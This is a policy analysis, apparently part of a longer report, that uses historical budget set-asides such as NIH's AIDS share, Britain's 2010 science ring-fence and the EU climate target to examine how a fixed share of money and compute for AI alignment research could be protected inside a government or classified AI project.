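In the early 1990s, when most people with AIDS died soon after their diagnosis, NIH and Congress agreed to spend about a tenth of NIH's budget on the disease. By 2015 that was $3 billion a year, according to *Less funding for AIDS* in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. No statute set the 10% share, but the law required a yearly plan with priorities and objectives. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *FY 2015 Trans-NIH Plan for HIV-Related Research* describes this plan as covering all of NIH's work on AIDS.

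That office managed the money flexibly. COSSA, an association of social science organizations, reported that the office divided the AIDS budget among NIH's institutes according to the plan, with no fixed formula, and could move up to 3% of it between them during the year. The office also reviewed expiring grants and shifted money away from topics that no longer seemed important, which helped it start a new effort to find a cure. NIH could therefore protect the total while changing the projects. OpenAI could have done the same with its 20% of compute when it broke up its Superalignment team.

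By 2015 drugs had made AIDS treatable in rich countries, and heart disease and Alzheimer's were killing far more Americans. Congress had omitted its usual instruction to preserve the 10% share from the previous year's spending documents. In December, NIH director Francis Collins told his advisers that no other disease received a fixed proportion and that the argument for keeping one for AIDS was "not a defensible one," according to a report carried by KNUST, a Ghanaian university. NIH dropped the share without a vote in Congress. Collins had earlier run the genome institute for 15 years, and could not abolish the 5% share there, though he could dissolve a troublesome advisory group.

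NIH also redirected $65 million of AIDS grants that year, about 2% of the total, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. The agency's new priorities favored vaccines, better treatments and a cure over research not directly related to HIV. Some of the 10% had evidently funded work only loosely connected to AIDS, which is likely to happen whenever an agency has a large quota to fill.

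Advocates then had to argue for dollar amounts. In January 2016, NMAC, an HIV advocacy group, asked President Obama for a $100 million increase that his administration had proposed the year before (NMAC 2016). NIH's AIDS spending stayed slightly above $3 billion for years while its total budget grew by more than half, so by fiscal 2023 AIDS research's share had fallen to about 7%. AIDS researchers never faced a sudden cut, but they missed out on most of NIH's growth.

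Ending the share was probably right, since the emergency that justified it had eased. It is harder to tell when alignment would become less urgent. An AI program's director might declare the problem solved because the latest model behaved well in tests, even if the next one was likely to be more dangerous.

### Britain's science ring-fence

On October 20, 2010, the British government announced its deepest spending cuts in decades. The department responsible for science was to lose about 7.1% a year for four years, or roughly 25% in total. But George Osborne, the finance minister, promised to hold the science budget at £4.6 billion a year and to ring-fence it, so that officials could not spend the money on anything else (Physics World's *UK science spared from budget cuts*). No statute backed the promise, which rested on the government's own spending plan and protected a fixed amount of cash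 rather than a percentage.

The government kept to the £4.6 billion, though inflation reduced what it could buy. BBC News' *Science in the Spending Review* gives the Treasury's estimate of the loss as just under 10% over the four years. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, cited an estimate of 14.4% and warned that research costs might rise faster than other prices. Before the decision, the Royal Society's *Comprehensive Spending Review 2010* (2010) had described a cash freeze as "painful but manageable." Science funding still did much better than the rest of its department's budget.

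The ring-fence covered running costs, such as grants and salaries. It excluded £1.4 billion for large facilities, which officials expected to fall by around half, according to PraxisAuril's *Spending review spares science budget from deep cuts*. Physics Today's *UK stabilizes some science funding* lists Britain's part in the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, among the unprotected projects. Ministers later restored some of the equipment money in separate announcements, such as £50 million for graphene research in 2011, but they chose which projects received it.

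The government had also redefined "the science budget" by putting English universities' research funding inside the ring-fence for the first time, as The Engineer's *Science minister announces funding plans* notes. That gave universities more certainty but made the new £4.6 billion hard to compare with earlier budgets. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011) recalculated the plans using the old definition and found an immediate fall of £200 million, or 4.8%, and a 12% cut by the end of the period, before inflation. Both descriptions were accurate, but they used different definitions of the budget.

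If an AI program protected alignment salaries and grants but bought its chips from an unprotected equipment budget, a spending cut could leave it with all its alignment researchers but only half the chips they needed.

### The European Union's climate target

For the budget period from 2014 to 2020, the EU set itself a target of putting at least a fifth of its money toward climate action. Officials counted spending in existing programs toward this target instead of creating a separate fund. They counted each item at 100%, 40% or nothing, depending on how much they expected it to help the climate. A €100 million farm subsidy at the 40% rate added €40 million to the climate total, whether or not the farmers' emissions fell.

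The European Commission announced that it had met the target with €216 billion in climate spending. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimated that this total was at least €72 billion too high. The true figure was probably about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget (Abnett, *EU Missed Climate Spending Target Despite Claiming It Was Met*, Reuters, 2022).

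*EU spending on climate action 'overstated' by €72 billion, auditors say* (Simon, 2022) reports that farming accounted for almost €60 billion of the overstatement. Half of the EU's reported climate spending was for agriculture, where emissions had not fallen. The auditors also thought the Commission had given too much credit for rail, electricity and biomass, and said that money reported as climate spending had not necessarily been spent.

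Officials reached 20% without falsifying anything, by choosing generous rates for counting subsidies that the EU was already paying. They had the most room to do this in the largest program they counted. The director of an AI laboratory could meet a target the same way, by giving partial credit to projects that improve both safety and capability.

The auditors were independent and thorough, but their report appeared in May 2022, more than a year after the budget period ended. Nobody had to make up the missing €72 billion. The EU raised its climate target to 30% for 2021–2027, and the auditors found that most of the problems with the earlier counts remained, EUbusiness reports.

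### Why some shares held

| Case | Legal basis | Share and base | Was it met? | What it bought | Main weakness or how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics | Statute since 1993, no expiry | At least 5%; the institute uses its extramural budget | Yes, on that base | More than 600 projects and a new academic field | Little influence over policy; stayed near the minimum |
| Small businesses | Statute since 1982, renewed periodically | 2.9% of extramural research obligations in fiscal 2015 | By eight of nine agencies that GAO could check | With its sister program, over $81 billion for more than 34,000 firms | Base miscounted; awards stopped for six months |
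| AIDS research | Understanding between NIH and Congress | About 10% of NIH's budget | Roughly, for about 25 years | About $3 billion a year by 2015 | NIH dropped it in 2015 |
| UK science | Government spending plan, 2011–2015 | £4.6 billion a year in cash | Yes, under a new definition | Smaller cuts than the rest of the department | Inflation; most facilities money left outside |
| EU climate | Political commitment, 2014–2020 | 20% of the whole budget | Officially yes; about 13% by the auditors' estimate | Mostly credit for existing programs | Generous counting |

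The percentages that Congress wrote into law have lasted longest. Agency heads could not drop them when their priorities changed, and changing the law required a majority in both chambers. But a statute alone didn't make the small-business share easy to enforce. Compliance improved while GAO kept publishing reports naming the agencies with missing figures, which suggests that regular outside checks helped.

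Separate money with its own grants also worked better than relabeling existing spending. Anyone can look up which ethics projects the genome institute funded, and the 5% goes to people a sequencing program would not otherwise pay. The EU's farm subsidies would have gone to the same farmers without a climate target. This is a reason to give alignment research a program with its own budget and staff, rather than require a laboratory to show that a third of its existing work qualifies.

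The shares that lasted were also small, which may explain why they lasted as much as their legal form does. A genome director who gives up 5% can still run nearly the same sequencing program. In the hypothetical AI laboratory with $300 million of research compute, 5% is $15 million, while the third that Bengio and colleagues proposed is $100 million. Managers would have a far stronger reason to look for a way around the larger share. None of these cases shows that a share that large can last for decades.

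Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the shares written into law were also the smallest. Auditors, historians or journalists chose to document these cases, whereas an agency that quietly abandons a small share leaves little record. The examples therefore probably make fixed shares look more durable than they are. All five reserved money rather than time on a machine that other teams wanted.

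None of the earlier fixed shares faced a race like the one between AI developers. The Human Genome Project's ethics grants came closest. They continued after 1998, when the project began competing with a company, Celera, to finish the sequence first. But cutting them would hardly have helped the project win, because they took only a twentieth of its money and used no sequencing machines. Alignment researchers, however, need the same chips as the team trying to beat a rival's model.

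## Protecting the share inside a state-run or classified AI project

In June 2026, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both showed interest in partial government ownership of AI companies, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. A government that built or took over frontier AI would control the alignment team's budget and chips, and could decide what outsiders may know about them. Advocates would probably have the most influence over the team's resources and the disclosure rules while Congress was writing the law that set up the project.

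### What published plans set aside for safety

Proposals for such a project have become more common. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). An article in Lawfare recommended the broader Apollo program as a model instead. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into public agencies and managing their research like that of the national laboratories. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers investment of $244 billion a year for three years. A third of that would be $81 billion a year, more than 7,000 times CAISI's current budget and far more than today's alignment researchers could use.

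The clearest safety share is in a European plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It proposes an international AI laboratory, named after the physics center near Geneva, that would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The laboratory would commit at least 25% of its spending on compute and staff to "foundational" programs, because resources might otherwise go to work that produces quick results. That would be €7.5–8.75 billion if the whole budget counted. The figure is probably a quarter because the plan has four focus areas and treats foundational research as at least as important as the other three.

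This 25% minimum would protect less alignment research than it seems to. Foundational programs include interpretability and designs with mathematical guarantees, but also work to make models reason more reliably and invent fewer facts. Any developer would pay for the latter work anyway, and it could fill the whole minimum. Tamper-resistant hardware for checking how people use AI chips wouldn't count because it falls under a different focus area.

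Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, which it presents as work in progress. Votes would depend on equity, and the United States would hold 52% of it, along with half of the project's compute. Every founding government would have a kill switch for the data centers. The treaty sets no share for safety research. It requires a two-thirds vote on matters such as releasing a model, but not on the budget, so the United States could cut alignment funding alone, by simple majority. Adding the safety share to the matters that need a two-thirds vote would prevent this.

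*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design for a US project. The project would have a separate team for each line of safety research and a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs. The board would vote on a "safety case," a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. The design doesn't reserve a share of money or compute for alignment. The project's leaders would have a strong reason to fund it, since they couldn't proceed without convincing the board, but they would still decide how much to spend.

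Some plans reserve time instead. In one scenario in AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it for automated alignment research. Other plans mainly describe the project's purpose. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single safety-focused institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government build models far stronger than companies can afford, to learn their dangers years early. That project could use nearly all its money and compute for training and still describe all of it as safety work.

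Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*), so advocates of reserving a share for alignment research still have a chance to shape that plan.

### A separate account under a separate official

If alignment research has its own appropriation account, the head of capability research can't simply reprogram the money. The head of capability research also can't sign the account's contracts or choose its projects if a different official runs it.

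The Defense Department has had an office like this since 1983, when Congress created a director of operational test and evaluation to check whether weapons work before the department buys them in quantity. The Senate confirms the director, who reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and has a separate appropriation account. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46 people, and ended its contractor support, though the account survived. A law protecting an alignment office would therefore need to set a minimum staff as well as a minimum budget. The President could still dismiss the office's head, and courts might strike down a law that prevented this.

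Separate accounts also make it easier to find out whether money has moved, because a transfer between them leaves a legal record. If priorities change within one account, there may be only competing descriptions of what happened. Stan reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission had attracted more than $5 billion in federal commitments for 278 projects by July 2026. Zhang writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

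### Multi-year money, transfer bans and mandatory spending

Multi-year money would help a classified project more than an ordinary one, because new researchers often wait more than six months for a security clearance. An alignment team that received one-year money in October might have nobody cleared to spend it until spring. A longer deadline keeps the money from expiring while the team waits, but it doesn't speed up the clearances.

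A ban on transfers out of the alignment account, written to override the Defense Secretary's general authority, would close the easiest legal route for taking the money. The project could still drain the account by billing it for shared costs. Suppose the project spends $1.2 billion a year on guards, buildings and electricity. If alignment has a third of the budget, its proportional charge is $400 million. A director who billed the alignment account for the full $1.2 billion would take another $800 million without a formal transfer. The law should also limit how much of the shared costs can be charged to the account.

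Congress could also fund alignment through mandatory spending, in which a permanent law provides the money instead of the yearly spending bills. A late budget or a hostile appropriations committee then couldn't stop the money by doing nothing, but Congress could still change the law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a public health fund that was to grow to $2 billion a year. In 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from the fund's future years to help avoid a reduction in Medicare payments to doctors. Mandatory money is also hard to win, because congressional budget rules would count ten years of a $3 billion-a-year alignment fund as a $30 billion cost. A President could also still withhold the money or delay its use.

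### Compute in the safety body's own name

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facility. The version of the memo from IAPS, a think tank, adds minimum allocations for the center and temporary access to classified computers through the Energy Department's laboratories. It suggests the first money could come from reprogramming, which would be quick, but a later administration could use the same procedure to take the money back.

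If the safety body owns its chips, nobody can push its jobs to the back of a shared queue. But the chips soon become outdated. Suppose a project has 100,000 chips and the safety body owns a third of them. The project then buys 200,000 new chips, each three times as fast, and gives them all to capability research. The safety body still has every chip it was promised, but its share of the project's computing power falls from 33% to under 5%. To prevent this, the law could give the safety body a third of each new generation of chips on the day the project starts using it.

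Ownership also makes sharing harder. Some alignment experiments need the whole cluster at once, and some capability jobs are urgent. The safety body could trade its third of the cluster for 100 days for the entire cluster for 33 days. If the capability team borrowed chips in an emergency, it could have to return 1.2 hours of chip time for every hour borrowed within three months, which would discourage it from declaring emergencies too often.

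The safety body also needs access to the project's newest model, but copying the model to a separate building would create a second target for foreign spies. The project could avoid this by reserving a section of the main data center for the safety body, run by administrators who answer to it. The project's director would still control the section's power supply and physical access.

### A release condition for capability money

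These protections all depend on someone defending the alignment money after Congress provides it. A release condition instead gives the capability team a reason to want that money spent.

Congress often holds back part of the Defense Department's money until the department meets a requirement. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 let the Secretary's office spend no more than 75% of its travel money until the department, among other things, gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Holding back the money for an AI project's next training run would give the project a much stronger reason to comply than holding back a quarter of a travel budget gives the Secretary's office.

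For a one-third share, the law would say that the project's capability obligations may never exceed twice its alignment obligations. Committing $1 billion to alignment would unlock $2 billion for capability, and alignment would always have at least a third of the two combined. In general, for a reserved share *s*:

capability obligations ≤ alignment obligations × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The multiple is three for a 25% share and four for a 20% share. The limit should apply to everything except alignment, because otherwise the project could avoid it by labeling a training run "infrastructure". An official who exceeded the limit would probably violate the Antideficiency Act.

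The table applies this rule to the hypothetical $9 billion program when its alignment office starts slowly. All amounts are running totals for the fiscal year, in billions of dollars.

| By the end of | Committed to alignment | Limit for capability | Planned for capability | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| March | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| June | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
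| September | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The alignment office meets its target for the year but still holds up $1.8 billion of other work in March. If the delay comes from a shortage of staff with security clearances or from OMB releasing the money late, the capability team is held up by a problem it didn't cause. An office head who opposed the whole project could also stall it by refusing to sign anything.

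Congress could soften this with an opening allowance. If the project could commit $1 billion to capability before the condition applied, the amount blocked in March would fall to $800 million. Congress could also let the project unlock capability money by depositing alignment money in a protected account that never expires, even before the office had chosen what to fund. That would prevent a stall, but unspent alignment money could pile up while capability research went ahead. Capping the unspent balance at one year's deposits would limit how far alignment spending could fall behind.

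Rushed alignment spending could be a worse problem than delayed spending. Suppose each dollar committed to alignment unlocks two dollars for capabilities. The project signs a $1 billion alignment contract with a friendly company on October 1, spends the unlocked $2 billion on a training run, and cancels $800 million of the contract in March. The remaining $200 million would have unlocked only $400 million. The rule should therefore subtract cancellations and block new capability commitments until alignment spending catches up. But if the training run has finished before the cancellation, the project will still have the stronger model.

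Counting payments instead of signatures would stop this trick, because the company would have to do the work first. But it would be too strict, because a three-year grant that pays out evenly would unlock only a third as much capability money in its first year, and a project that did everything right would still have to wait. Giving half the credit at signing and half as the researchers do the work seems a reasonable compromise. The separate alignment official should also be the only person who can sign the qualifying contracts, since that official gains nothing from unlocking capability money.

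The condition would also deter impoundment by a President who wanted the stronger model, because an administration that withheld $1 billion from alignment would lose the use of $2 billion for capability. It would not deter a President who wanted to shut down the project.

Any President would want the power to waive the alignment share in an emergency, and Congress would probably grant it. The length of the waiver matters a great deal because a program that spends $6 billion a year on capability commits about $1 billion in 60 days, which could pay for a large training run. Congress could require the project to make up the missing alignment money afterwards.

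A condition on money also does not cover resources that the government gets for free. Forethought's draft treaty lets members contribute services or products instead of cash, and a company might donate a cluster. Capability research on donated chips would obligate little money, so the law would need a matching limit on GPU-hours. The project's scheduling software could enforce that limit by blocking new capability jobs once such jobs had used twice as many GPU-hours as alignment jobs.

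The release condition applies whether or not anyone finds that a model is dangerous. IFP's plan to move resources away from automated AI research would take effect only after a risk threshold had been passed, and Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge the evidence at each stage. Unlike a spending ratio, both respond to actual danger. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and a ratio can start funding the necessary research on the first day.

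### What secrecy changes

Congress can write binding amounts into a classified document. The yearly intelligence authorization acts give legal force to a secret schedule of amounts, while the public learns only the total for national intelligence. Congress could use such a schedule to reserve a third of an AI project's money for alignment, but outside experts couldn't check whether that third was a minimum ("not less than") or a maximum ("up to").

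Most members of Congress would know little more. House members can usually ask to read the classified parts of the intelligence bill in a secure room, but without most of the staff who help them understand a budget. Officials told Congress even less in 1944, when they briefed a handful of its leaders on the Manhattan Project and most other members voted for the project's money without knowing what it was for.

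The Defense Department could restrict knowledge further by making the AI project a special access program, which even people with top-secret clearances need separate approval to know about. By law, the department must tell the defense committees about a new program 30 days before it starts and report its costs every year. For the most sensitive programs, the Secretary can leave information out of these reports and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee and defense subcommittee, about a dozen of the 535 members of Congress. Even they would have to ask to see the split between alignment and capability research, because the law requires the department to report a program's cost but not to break it down by type of research.

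The choice of agency affects who can audit the split. GAO can review secret Defense Department programs if its staff receive access. If an intelligence agency ran the project, GAO would probably see much less, because the intelligence community's own rules generally bar it from reviewing intelligence funding. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise, like the one Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction. That would help, but the Secretary of Defense can stop the department's regular inspector general from auditing certain sensitive matters and must only tell Congress why. A President can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

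Secrecy would also keep researchers from speaking publicly. The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute because Jan Leike said so on X and other people talked to a reporter. In a classified project, a similar post could be a crime. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal channel for dissent, in which a representative can argue a case for an anonymous employee and a panel must resolve it. The proposal mainly concerns unsafe models, but it could also cover a safety team that isn't getting its share of compute. No one has tested whether existing whistleblower law protects people who use such channels.

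Congress could require the project to publish alignment's share of its money and compute once a year, as a single percentage, with an opinion from an auditor who has a security clearance. A percentage without a total reveals little about the project's size. A rival might infer from weekly figures when a large training run had begun, but a yearly average published several months late would hide the timing.

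### How Britain would protect a share

In Britain, the government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament rarely makes ministers spend money against their wishes. Only ministers can propose new spending. MPs can vote to reduce or reject a spending request, but they last did so in 1919.

The Treasury sets separate limits for each department's day-to-day and capital spending, and most research counts as capital. Parliament approves these limits in documents called Estimates, which also list smaller budget headings. A department can generally move money between headings under the same limit, within rules set by the Treasury, so a heading for alignment research would bind ministers about as weakly as a figure in a US committee report. Moving capital money into day-to-day spending is harder and needs the Treasury's agreement. An alignment team might therefore have plenty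 of money for chips but be unable to pay for routine administration.

The Treasury can also ring-fence an amount, as it did for science in 2010, so that a department needs the Treasury's permission to spend it on anything else. This protects alignment funding from the department but not from the Treasury, which can lift the ring-fence without a vote.

Another check comes from the senior civil servant in each department, called the accounting officer. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that the officer considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer must ask for a written direction. The officer must then carry out the direction, and the government normally publishes it. In 2022 the head of the Home Office asked for a direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda because there was too little evidence that it would be good value. The exchange became public within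 days, and the plan went ahead. A minister who moved money from alignment to a training run might not need a direction, since an officer could easily consider the training run good value. If the project were secret, the government could also delay publishing a direction.

An act of Parliament may not be enough to protect a fixed share of spending. A 2015 British law requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Ministers were able to cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 without repealing the law, because it only requires them to explain a missed target to Parliament and rules out enforcement in court. A British alignment law would need a stronger remedy, such as releasing the rest of the project's money only if alignment research receives its share.

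Britain could also make the AI Security Institute a separate department with its own Estimate, as the Food Standards Agency is. Ministers could still cut its budget, but they would have to show the cut to Parliament instead of making it inside a larger department. For a secret project, the money might instead go into the single account that funds Britain's intelligence agencies. The public sees only that account's total. A nine-member parliamentary committee can examine the agencies' spending in private, but ministers can withhold some of the most sensitive information.
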